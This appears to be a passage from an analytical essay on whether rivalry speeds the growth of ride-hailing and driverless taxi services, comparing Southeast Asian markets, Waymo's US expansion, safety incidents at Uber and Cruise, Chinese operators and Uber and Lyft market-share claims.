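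However, the slowdown in 2018 may not be real. Digital News Asia's *Digital payment adoption a challenge in SEA* points out that the 2018 report added food delivery to ride-hailing, and the report also seems to have revised the earlier estimates. ChinaTravelNews, citing the report, said the market had quadrupled since 2015 to almost $8 billion. That implies less than $2 billion for 2015 even with food delivery included, whereas the earlier estimate was about $2.5 billion for rides alone. If the 2017 estimate was too high by the same proportion, the true figure was around $4 billion, and ride sales grew by about 50% in 2018.

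The pandemic makes the later years just as hard to interpret. Grab's filings show ride sales of about $3.2 billion in 2020, $2.8 billion in 2021 and $4.1 billion in 2022. The 2023 edition of the Google report forecast that transport would not pass its pre-pandemic level until 2024. Several years of growth therefore only made up for losses during the pandemic, and they don't show how fast the market would have grown if Uber had stayed.

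Sales can also rise because fares rise. People in the region took about 8 million rides a day in 2018, and sales per ride were roughly $2. If the average ride cost 25% more in 2025 than in 2018, the 85% increase in sales would mean 48% more rides. Google reports that companies have been cutting discounts to become profitable, and the companies kept about 16% of sales as revenue in 2025, up from 14% in 2023.

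Meanwhile, the companies also began competing in food delivery. Xinhua's *Southeast Asia digital economy to reach 368 bln USD in 2026* (2026) forecasts $40 billion for rides and food delivery together, up 15% from 2025. Rides came to $11.5 billion in 2025 across all ten countries that the newer reports cover, so food delivery must have been around $23 billion, more than ten times its 2018 level. Grab and Gojek would probably have spent more on winning riders if they hadn't been spending so much on food delivery.

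### Countries with a strong rival and countries without

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems, since the pandemic hit all of them. Gojek launched in Singapore in November 2018, about eight months after Uber left. CCCS had said in September that Gojek might not have considered entering without CCCS's interim orders, which gave other apps access to drivers who would otherwise have been tied to Grab, so the remedies probably helped bring in a second large company. But Grab remained well ahead, and in 2024 it dropped a plan to buy Trans-cab, a taxi company with about 2,500 vehicles, after CCCS provisionally found that the purchase would harm competition.

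Gojek also entered Vietnam in 2018 and Thailand in 2019. It sold its Thai business in 2021 and left Vietnam in September 2024. Like Uber, it found that being in second place in several countries at once was expensive.

The table shows combined sales of rides and food delivery from the Google reports. The ASEAN Post's *2018* gives Singapore's 2018 figure. Singapore's 2024 figure is calculated from the $6 billion and 12% growth that TechNode Global reports for 2025.

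| Country | Grab's main rivals | 2018 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Gojek throughout | $3.7 billion | $9 billion | 2.4 times |
| Singapore | Gojek from late 2018 | $1.8 billion | $5.4 billion | 3 times |
| Vietnam | Gojek until 2024, Be, Xanh SM from 2023 | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | 8 times |

Indonesia's market grew more slowly than Singapore's, even though Grab had Singapore almost to itself for most of a year and a large lead afterward. If strong rivals were the main cause of growth, Indonesia should have grown faster. Vietnam had the most rivals and grew fastest, but it also started from a very low level, and its economy was growing quickly. Including food delivery makes the comparison less reliable, because people in Singapore spend far more on a delivered meal than people in Indonesia.

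In the Philippines, the natural example of a country without a strong rival, the transport regulator limited the number of ride-hailing cars in Manila to 65,000 in 2018. Slow growth there could reflect that limit as easily as a lack of competitors.

### An entrant that brought its own cars

Xanh SM, Vietnam's newest large competitor, is the closest parallel to a robotaxi company. It began in Hanoi in April 2023. Its founder, Pham Nhat Vuong, also controls the electric car maker VinFast, which supplies the cars. Xanh SM used its own fleet and hired drivers to work shifts, whereas Grab relies on drivers who bring their own vehicles. Xanh SM therefore pays for idle cars itself, as Waymo does.

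Within two years Xanh SM had caught up with Grab. Mordor Intelligence, a market research company, put Xanh SM's share of Vietnam's taxi and car-hailing market at about 37% in the last quarter of 2024, slightly ahead of Grab's. Gojek and Uber had both failed to catch up with Grab using an app and discounts. Because Xanh SM was related to a carmaker, VinFast, it could add cars without first persuading thousands of drivers to leave Grab, and VinFast gained a customer. VinFast sold most of the cars it delivered in 2023 to affiliated companies, so Vuong may have been willing to accept losses on rides to sell cars.

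It is less clear that Xanh SM made the market grow faster. Vietnamese sales of rides and food had already reached about $3 billion in 2022, six times the 2018 figure, before the company put its first car on the road. They were about $4 billion in 2024. The 2022 and 2024 figures are rounded to the nearest billion, so sales could have grown by anything from almost nothing to 80% over those two years. Xanh SM certainly added vehicles, but many of its passengers must have come from Grab and ordinary taxis. Its success is better evidence that a fleet owner can overtake an established app than that competition enlarges the market.

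Xanh SM has since taken the same approach abroad, opening in Jakarta in December 2024 and in Manila in 2025. Its Manila service may eventually provide the test of competition that Gojek couldn't provide in the Philippines.

### Indonesia's two remaining companies

Indonesia kept two strong companies after Uber left, which casts doubt on the claim that one of them had to leave too. Grab reported its first quarterly profit at the end of 2023. GoTo, which owns Gojek, had positive operating earnings for 2024, excluding interest, tax and some other costs. Both improved their results partly by cutting discounts. The companies were right in 2018 that fares had to rise, but fares could rise while two companies were competing.

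Grab and GoTo have nevertheless discussed a merger on and off for years. Together they have about 91% of Indonesia's ride-hailing market, by Euromonitor's estimate. A deal would also combine the two largest apps in Singapore and undo much of what CCCS had achieved there. The talks became more serious in 2025, and in November an Indonesian minister said the government was involved. But in March 2026, Grab said it wasn't pursuing a deal.

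The usual arguments about mergers apply, but in 2018 Grab could also tell regulators that a merger would end heavy losses. Two profitable companies would have to rely more on the savings from a single network, which are probably smallest in Indonesia's big cities. Jakarta has so many motorcycle taxis that riders can usually find one nearby on either app.

On 1 May 2026, Indonesia's President Prabowo Subianto announced a limit on the commissions ride-hailing companies can charge, and from 1 July Grab and GoTo cut theirs on motorcycle trips from 20% to 8%, according to The Straits Times' *GoTo, Grab to cut driver commissions to 8% in Indonesia* (2026). On a fare of 10,000 rupiah, the driver's share rises by 15%, from 8,000 to 9,200 rupiah, and the company's falls by 60%, from 2,000 to 800.

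The limit on commissions gives drivers roughly what they might hope to get from fierce competition, and it would protect them from higher commissions if the two companies merged. It does much less for riders, because a company that earns 800 rupiah a trip can't afford to give back 1,000 in discounts for long. The limit also makes a merger more attractive, because cutting discounts and sharing overheads are among the few ways left to raise profits, and both are easier without a rival.

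Even without a merger, the limit could leave Indonesia with one large company if the other decided that the market was no longer worth serving. In June Grab denied rumours that it would leave and said it would keep investing there, according to Khalisha (2026), in *Grab denies rumors of Indonesia exit*. The first results since then suggest that it can afford to. Grab's revenue rose 27% to $1.11 billion in the third quarter, and it raised its forecast for the year, according to Ekarina (2026), in *Grab Naikkan Proyeksi Kinerja 2026, Pengguna Aktif Tembus 57 Juta*. But that revenue comes from eight countries and includes deliveries and loans, so it could have grown even if Indonesian motorcycle rides had become unprofitable.

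## Whether self-driving services spread faster with more rivals

Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold between May 2024 and April 2025, when no other American company was selling rides with nobody at the wheel. They only doubled over the next 16 months, while Tesla and then Zoox entered the market. If more rivals reliably made robotaxis spread faster, we would expect growth to have sped up as those companies entered. But other things also changed in those years, and the number of companies selling rides is a poor measure of how much competition Waymo expected.

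### Waymo's growth and the number of sellers

Waymo doesn't publish regular ride counts, so the table combines its announcements with later reports. The rides and cities for February 2026 come from Hong, the rides and cars for August from Platform Aeronaut, and the rides for November from Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Recalls help in estimating fleet size because a software recall can cover every car a company runs. One in June 2026 covered nearly 3,800 Waymos, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). The last column includes Waymo itself.

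| Date | Waymo rides a week | Waymo cars | Waymo cities | US companies selling driverless rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | under 450 | 2 | 2 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | about 670 | 3 | 1 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | about 1,500 | 4 | 1 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | about 3,000 | 6 | 2 |
| August 2026 | about 500,000 | about 3,800 | 11 | 3 |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | about 4,000 | 15 | 3 |

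The first row includes free rides because Waymo couldn't yet charge for driverless trips in San Francisco. Sources also count the cities differently. dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) put the total at 14 cities at the start of September, and Las Vegas made it 15. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counted only 13 operating areas in November, perhaps because some areas contain more than one city.

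Cruise was the second seller of driverless rides in 2023. That August, California let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides all over San Francisco at any hour. Cruise then had up to 300 cars on the streets at night, and Waymo had about 250 in the city. Cruise stopped in October 2023, and Waymo was the only seller for more than two years. Tesla opened in Austin in June 2025, but an employee rode in every car until January 2026. Zoox gave free rides in Las Vegas from September 2025 and began charging in August 2026. Motional, which is mostly owned by Hyundai, became the fourth seller on 2 December 2026.

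| Period | Waymo's rivals | Growth per month | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 – May 2024 | Cruise, until October | 14% | 3,300 |
| May 2024 – April 2025 | None | 16% | 18,200 |
| April 2025 – August 2026 | Tesla, then Zoox | 4% | 15,600 |

Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so the slower percentage growth in the last row isn't surprising. But the number of rides Waymo added each month also fell slightly once it had rivals again. Its growth didn't slow after it lost Cruise, its only competitor.

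Measured by vehicles in service, Waymo's deployment sped up when rivals returned. The company added about 75 cars a month between May 2024 and April 2025, and about 144 a month over the next 16 months. But its rides grew more slowly in the second period because each car was less busy. A car gave about 11 rides a day in May 2024, 24 in April 2025 and 19 in August 2026.

Tesla and Zoox can't have taken enough passengers to explain this, since they had only about 100 cars between them in August. By then, Waymo had opened in seven more cities, usually with small fleets, and had stopped using freeways for part of the summer. Both changes probably left Waymo's cars with fewer riders.

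### Other reasons for the same pattern

Waymo's growth in 2024 followed 15 years of work on its driving system. The company had already learned to operate in San Francisco, which is harder to drive in than suburban Phoenix, so it could add cars there without solving many new problems. California also let it start charging for rides in Los Angeles in March 2024. A company with a working product, new permits and long waiting lists can grow quickly without a rival.

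Cheaper cars explain less of that early growth, because Waymo's cheaper model, the Ojai, only started carrying the public in 2026. Platform Aeronaut reports estimates of $175,000 to $500,000 for each of Waymo's older Jaguars, including equipment, compared with about $75,000 for the Ojai. The Ojai should have made growth easier, but it arrived in the period when growth was slowest.

Waymo may also have been responding to rivals that hadn't launched yet. Elon Musk had been promising robotaxis since 2019, and Tesla showed its Cybercab in October 2024. If Waymo was hurrying to establish itself first, as the theory of pre-emption predicts, it was competing even when it had no active rivals. This argument is reasonable, but it makes it hard to test whether services spread faster with more rivals, because some company has been promising to sell robotaxi rides in every year since Waymo began.

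Rapid growth may also have attracted rivals. Hyundai, Amazon and Tesla could see from Waymo's success in 2024 that people would pay for driverless rides, which gave them more reason to keep spending. In that case, the rivals would have arrived just as growth was slowing for other reasons.

One company's record over three periods isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against a simple rule that more sellers mean faster growth. Comparing places in the same year is a little more informative, because Waymo uses much the same technology everywhere.

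### California and Texas

Waymo still has no competitor selling driverless rides in California. Zoox offers free trips in San Francisco but needs approval from two state agencies before it can charge, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). Tesla runs cars without safety monitors only in Texas and Florida.

State records show that Waymo's monthly rides in California more than tripled from about 312,000 in August 2024 to about 1.02 million in September 2025, then rose by half to 1.53 million in September 2026. Hubbard calculates that average weekly rides in September 2026 were only 8% above April's weekly peak of 330,400. Competition for passengers from other robotaxis can't explain this slowdown, and the threat from Tesla elsewhere evidently wasn't enough to prevent it.

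Texas looks more like a race. Tesla's total of registered driverless cars there first passed Waymo's on 10 November 2026. Waymo soon retook the lead, but on 17 November Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs, which raised its total to 1,507 cars, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Waymo's Texas registrations equal about a third of its national fleet.

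But Waymo would have needed many cars in Texas anyway, because it was opening in Dallas and Houston as well as growing in Austin. Registration also doesn't show that a car is carrying passengers. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in the state, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders won't have spotted every car in use, so the number in service lies between the two figures.

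Waymo has also kept expanding in places without such competition. In October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). No other company was selling driverless rides in at least four of those five places.

The clearer benefit of a second company is its own driving. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla had driven 380,000 miles with no one supervising in the car by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September. Between those dates it averaged a little over 100,000 miles a week. In its best week in October it drove 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring. Unless Waymo would otherwise have driven those miles, Tesla had raised the national total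 by roughly 14%.

Tesla is also adding production capacity. IT之家 reports that Tesla plans to stop making the Cybertruck in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for more Cybercabs, and to spend €3 billion on its Berlin site, where a new plant could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. Tesla has missed many such targets. Still, Waymo buys its vehicles from other manufacturers, so if it were the only robotaxi company, probably no one would be planning factories on this scale.

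### Where the money and engineers went

Uber's self-driving unit, Argo AI and Cruise all closed or were sold between 2020 and 2024, and very little of their money or staff went to the surviving robotaxi services.

Uber's exit came closest to strengthening a rival. In 2020 the pandemic had cut Uber's rides, the company had promised investors a profit, and its self-driving unit was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That December it agreed to give the unit, with about 1,200 employees, to Aurora, a self-driving developer half that size, in exchange for shares. It also invested $400 million in Aurora. But Aurora chose to work on freight first, and in 2025 it launched self-driving trucks in Texas rather than a taxi service.

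After Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo in 2022, Ford put about 550 of Argo's former employees into a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, to develop driver-assistance features. Argo's founders started a self-driving trucking company, Stack AV, with backing from SoftBank.

GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Two months later, it laid off about half of Cruise's remaining staff and moved most of the rest to driver assistance. Other robotaxi developers probably hired some of Cruise's engineers, but none took over its driving system.

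Waymo did find it easier to raise money after Cruise stopped. It raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, a year later, and $16 billion in February 2026. The second round valued it at $126 billion, up from $45 billion, according to Platform Aeronaut. In October 2026 it also borrowed $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone, Hong reports. The 400,000 driverless rides Waymo was giving each week by February 2026 probably persuaded investors more than the lack of competitors. That lack may have helped, but Tesla was also selling driverless rides by then.

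Motional nearly closed too. It stopped its commercial service in 2024 and cut about 40% of its staff after one of its two owners, the car-parts company Aptiv, stopped funding it, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). Hyundai, the other owner, put in another $1 billion. While the service was stopped, Motional replaced its old driving system with a single AI model that does everything from sensing the road to steering, as Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) describes. Closing Motional in 2024 would have saved Hyundai that money, but there would now be three services selling driverless rides instead of four.

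### The death in Tempe

A common objection to rivalry is that it encourages companies to put unsafe cars on the road. The worst case so far came before anyone in America was selling fully driverless rides. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel, who was supposed to take over if needed, was watching a television programme on a phone.

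The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents for the federal government, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it erased the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the car's path.

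The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly and failing to supervise its operators, and Arizona for weak oversight. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The company had no safety manager for the programme and no formal safety plan.

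The NTSB blamed Uber's safety culture but didn't establish whether competition had made it worse. Other evidence shows that at least some of Uber's leaders thought of self-driving as a race. In February 2018, at Waymo's trade-secrets trial against Uber, the jury saw a 2016 message from Anthony Levandowski to Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive. Levandowski, who soon afterward led Uber's self-driving work, wrote that they had to win and that second place was the first loser. However, Uber had dismissed him ten months before the crash.

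The New York Times reported five days after Herzberg's death that Uber wanted to start a driverless service by the end of 2018, and that its test cars were struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions. Uber had no realistic chance of meeting that deadline safely with cars that unreliable. The report is good evidence that Uber was in a hurry, but weaker evidence that rivalry caused the crash, because a company with no competitors can also supervise its operators badly.

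The crash affected Uber most. Arizona's governor suspended its tests, and Uber stopped testing everywhere for nine months and closed its Arizona operation. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Toyota and Nvidia temporarily paused their road tests. Waymo kept testing, and in December 2018 it opened its first commercial service in the Phoenix suburbs, near where Herzberg died.

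### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise already ran a paid robotaxi service when its accident happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to study the accident, found that the driving system had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, but an attentive human driver would have known that somebody was under the car and would not have moved it.

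Cruise's response hurt the company more than the accident did. In meetings with regulators, its staff showed a video of the accident but didn't point out the dragging, and poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing that part clearly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its response, blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The lawyers found no evidence that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators in those meetings, though Cruise had an interest in that conclusion. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

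The Quinn Emanuel report covered how Cruise handled the aftermath, so it offers little evidence on whether Cruise had launched too early. In November 2023, people inside the company told The New York Times that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had put speed ahead of safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. If they were right, Cruise drew the wrong lesson from ride-hailing. Uber could recruit thousands of drivers who already knew how to avoid pedestrians, but every car Cruise added had the same weaknesses as the others.

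There were also warnings before the accident. San Francisco's fire chief had complained that robotaxis were blocking emergency crews. In August 2023, a week after the state let Cruise charge for rides at all hours, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then made the company halve its fleet. Cruise was launching or testing in about a dozen other cities at the time.

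The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Vogt resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. The known penalties were small: $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California. Cruise's whole business ended because it lost its permits and GM's confidence.

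A crash could also slow deployment by turning people against robotaxis in general, but the Cruise accident doesn't seem to have had much of this effect. In the yearly survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 68% of drivers said in early 2023 that they were afraid of self-driving cars, and 66% did a year later. California delayed Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles by a few weeks, then approved it in March 2024. Waymo's rides quintupled in the following year.

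If the company at fault pays most of the cost of an accident, competition might encourage caution, since a careless company can lose its market to a careful one. This works only if managers expect to be caught and have enough to lose. Suppose launching a year early would earn a company an extra $200 million but raise its chance of a ruinous accident by five percentage points. A company worth $10 billion would do better financially to wait, because the added risk would cost it $500 million on average. A company worth $1 billion would lose only $50 million on average, so it would do better to launch early, as would one that expects its investors to leave unless it launches soon. The greatest danger may therefore come from companies that are far behind.

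### Incidents and permits since 2025

Waymo, the leader, had the most serious regulatory setback of 2026. On 5 November three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. No one was hurt. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

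Similar incidents in May had led to the earlier freeway halt. Sataua reports that Waymo made corrections and returned gradually from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo's trips are slower and less useful without freeways, so it would have wanted to return quickly even if Tesla hadn't been catching up. The problems after its return therefore don't show that competition rushed it. Waymo had also tested on freeways for years before it first took the public onto them in California, in November 2025, which suggests it wasn't trying to launch as early as possible.

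The first halt seems to have slowed deployment. Waymo's rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, and then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard thinks the freeway halt fits that dip, although the data can't prove it. If the second halt has a similar effect, Waymo would lose about 32,000 rides a week in California alone, or 9% of September's level.

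At the same time, Waymo's reported collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, and the rate fell from roughly 10 to 6 per million miles. Some of the drop in the rate came from driving more empty miles, but collisions per ride also fell, by 29%. Waymo says its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and cars.

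The newer companies have driven too little for a fair comparison. Tesla reported 22 crashes to federal regulators in its first year, according to Platform Aeronaut, and in three of them a remote operator was moving the car. A Zoox vehicle drove into the scene of a fire in Las Vegas, and the company recalled its fleet. Neither company's service ended as a result.

Regulators also loosened several limits in 2026. In July, federal officials exempted Zoox from some vehicle rules, letting it deploy up to 5,000 cars without steering wheels over two years. In August, California expanded Waymo's permitted area from five counties to 18. These decisions don't suggest that regulators are trying to restrict the number of companies.

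### China's several operators

China is a useful comparison because Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have all run driverless services there for years. In November 2025, Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis, Pony.ai had 961 and WeRide had about 750, by the companies' own counts, which include some cars abroad. Together they had about 2,700, compared with about 2,500 for Waymo.

China, with three large operators, and the United States, with one, also grew at about the same speed and reached about the same scale. Baidu gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about three times as many as a year earlier, and reached 250,000 a week that October. Waymo's yearly rides more than tripled in 2025 to 15 million, an average of 290,000 a week.

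China is not well ahead, even though its robotaxis are much cheaper. Baidu put the price of its RT6 at about $28,000 in 2024. At that price, $100 million would buy about 3,600 RT6s, compared with about 1,300 of Waymo's Ojais at Platform Aeronaut's estimate. But human drivers earn much less in China, so replacing them saves less money. Chinese cities also grant permits in stages, first with a safety driver and later without, and an operator has to repeat much of the process in each city.

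The operators also concentrate on different cities. Baidu's largest service is in Wuhan, while Pony.ai and WeRide are strongest in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Beijing. Robotaxi riders in Wuhan have had little more choice than riders in San Francisco.

China's low vehicle prices probably come more from competition among its carmakers and lidar manufacturers than from competition among its robotaxi services. American operators can also benefit from that competition. The Chinese company Zeekr builds the Ojai for Waymo, and Platform Aeronaut mentions that an unnamed American robotaxi company ordered $40 million of lidar from Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer. Having many suppliers could therefore speed up deployment even where only one company sells rides.

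In spring 2026 a system failure stopped roughly a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan traffic and left some passengers stuck inside. Bloomberg reported in April that the authorities had then stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, which prevented other operators from expanding as well. By contrast, California suspended Cruise in 2023 but let Waymo continue.

Having more companies makes it more likely that some service keeps growing after an accident if regulators punish only the company at fault, but it makes a general halt more likely if they stop everyone. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the others. With one company, the chance that all service halts is 10% under either approach. With four, it is 34% if regulators stop everyone after any failure, and 0.01% if they stop only the companies that fail.

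Chinese companies have been expanding abroad. Pony.ai and Uber agreed in August to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities, according to Platform Aeronaut. Chinese and American operators could therefore compete in the same European cities, which they have not done on a large scale in China or the United States.

### Nevada's permits and the cars to fill them

The number of robotaxis a regulator allows can be a poor guide to how many are deployed. On 20 August 2026, Nevada's transport regulator raised the number allowed around Las Vegas to 7,100, including 5,000 for Tesla, which was far more than were in service nationwide. The new limits apply to the first 12 months of each permit.

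The decision sharply changed Tesla's position. A day earlier, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that the state had allowed Tesla only 10 cars, with a top speed of 45 miles an hour and no airport pickups. The new approval covers the airport area, but the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) said companies would also need permission from the county's aviation department to serve it.

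The 120-day deadline for starting service runs from the day the state issues a permit, not from the day of the vote. The state issues a permit only after its staff have checked that the company meets the conditions, which include vehicle inspections, insurance and a 24-hour contact for emergency services. A company that isn't ready may therefore have more time than Platform Aeronaut calculated when it put the deadline in mid-December.

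Waymo opened to the public around the Las Vegas Strip on 14 September (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). Zoox joined Uber's app on 16 November, and Motional followed with driverless rides on 2 December (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). According to Modern Robotics, Motional will start with a small fleet and doesn't yet serve the airport, and industry sources don't expect any company to reach its permitted number of vehicles in 2027.

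Tesla received the largest allowance but doesn't seem to have started service. Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) named only Waymo and Zoox as the services Motional was joining, and Kothari reported that the Cybercab was still operating only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami to follow on 10 December. Even without Tesla, three companies sell driverless rides in Las Vegas, which may make it the best place to study rivalry in 2027. It would be more useful if Nevada published monthly ride counts, as California does.

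The obstacles to deployment now differ by company. Zoox says its California factory can build more than 10,000 vehicles a year, but the company had only about 100 in September and still couldn't charge passengers in San Francisco. Lack of permission limits Zoox in its home state, and demand may too. Its chief executive, Aicha Evans, has warned that running a paid service will be difficult in a new way.

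Waymo has more permission to operate on city streets than it can use, but too little on freeways. To reach its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, it would also have to add roughly 1,200 a month, about eight times its average rate between April 2025 and August 2026. Each car will need a place to charge and someone to clean it. Waymo's remote staff had to help its stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides.

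More cars alone won't be enough to meet Waymo's other target, a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November it was providing just over half that many rides a week, even though it already seemed to have spare cars in California.

Tesla looks least likely to run out of vehicles. Condon's *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* reports that the company put dozens of Cybercabs on Austin's streets in early September. Tesla registered 285 in Texas on a single day in late November. The Cybercab's chief engineer has said he would be extremely happy with 2,500 cars in Las Vegas in the first year, or about 48 a week. Tesla can evidently build cars faster than that, so its slower progress in putting them into service suggests that the driving system, or preparing it for each new city, is the harder part.

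## Robotaxi fares and the size of the ride market

A robotaxi ride adds to the ride market only if the passenger wouldn't otherwise have taken an Uber, a Lyft or a taxi. To measure that growth, we need to know how many rides people would have taken without robotaxis.

### Why market shares don't show growth

Donnelly (2025), in *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco*, reported that Uber had 66% of rides within Waymo's service area in August 2023 and Lyft had 34%. By the end of 2024, Uber had 55% and Lyft had 22%, about the same share as Waymo. Waymo may have taken nearly a quarter of Uber and Lyft's business, but the same shares are also consistent with very different outcomes, depending on how much the total number of rides changed. The table assumes 100 rides in 2023 and assigns Waymo the remaining 23% in 2024.

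| Total rides in late 2024 | Uber | Lyft | Waymo | Change for Uber and Lyft together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 22 | 23 | −23 |
| 130 | 72 | 29 | 30 | 0 |
| 160 | 88 | 35 | 37 | +23 |

Even a reliable total wouldn't show how many rides Waymo added to the market. Suppose the market did grow from 100 rides to 130, with Uber and Lyft still giving 100 between them and Waymo giving 30. If Uber and Lyft would have grown to 115 without Waymo, then Waymo added 15 rides to the market and took the other 15 from them, even though all 30 look new.

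rides added = all rides with robotaxis − all rides there would have been without them

Measuring the effect of rivalry requires comparing a city that has competing robotaxi companies with a city that has one, not with a city that has none. If Waymo alone would bring the market to 130 rides, and Waymo and Tesla together would bring it to 134, Tesla's entry adds four rides, no matter how many rides Tesla itself provides.

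The shares are also disputed. In *Lyft gains as CEO says San Francisco share losses could be overblown* (2024), Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, put Lyft's share of the same area at 30.6% in November 2024, almost unchanged from a year before. Risher may have left out Waymo's rides. Without them, Donnelly's figures would give Lyft 29%, much closer to Risher's number but still down from 34%.

### What Uber and Lyft report

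The claim that robotaxis enlarge the market rests largely on statements by Uber and Lyft, which both want investors to believe that robotaxis won't ruin their businesses.

Lyft (2026) reported in August that its rides within the San Francisco robotaxi area had grown about 20% in a year. It called this its strongest growth among markets with robotaxis, whereas Platform Aeronaut described it as Lyft's strongest growth in any market. The 20% may include bike rides, because Lyft also runs San Francisco's bike-share scheme.

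Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) claimed that robotaxis had enlarged the whole market in San Francisco, where Uber's trips were growing faster than in the rest of the country. The zones Waymo serves in Austin and Atlanta were among Uber's fastest-growing areas in the United States. Uber gave no growth rates for these places. Some of its new riders in Austin and Atlanta may have been Lyft customers who installed Uber's app to ride in a Waymo.

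Six months later, Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) said its share of the market had risen over the past year in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, both citywide and where robotaxis operate. A higher share doesn't by itself show that the market grew, but Lyft's rides in San Francisco grew by 20%. If Uber and Waymo both gained share there, Lyft almost certainly lost some, so the whole market must have grown by more than 20%. This assumes that Uber counts Waymo as part of the market and that the two companies mean roughly the same area by "San Francisco".

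Robotaxis needn't be the main cause of growth of over 20%. Uber said in the same remarks that Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the American markets where its prices had fallen most. Its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Uber was reinvesting its insurance savings in the market, especially in California, and that trip growth there had clearly picked up as a result. Lyft also credited California's insurance reform with increasing demand.

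Insurance savings can't explain all of the growth, because Uber's trips in San Francisco were already growing faster in 2025, before most of those savings arrived, and the California savings don't apply to Phoenix. But in Phoenix, Uber claimed only a higher market share, which it could have won from Lyft. San Francisco was also still recovering from the pandemic, so demand there might have risen without robotaxis.

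YipitData found that people who started using Waymo made more trips in total. Its sample was small and unusual, but the finding is better evidence because it doesn't rely on Uber's or Lyft's explanation of their own growth.

### California's totals

California's regulator counts rides by every company, which should help in measuring the size of the ride market. Donnelly cites the regulator's figures of 300–320 million Uber and Lyft trips a year in the state, or 25–27 million a month. Waymo's monthly rides there rose by about 510,000 between September 2025 and September 2026.

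Waymo enlarged the state's ride market by about 2% if all those additional rides were new, or took about 2% of Uber and Lyft's trips if they all came from those companies. Either effect would be hard to see in statewide totals, because insurance savings and fare changes can move ridership by much more. Monthly counts for each company by neighbourhood would be much more useful, because Waymo has a far larger share in central San Francisco than in California as a whole.

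### Fewer trips per driver

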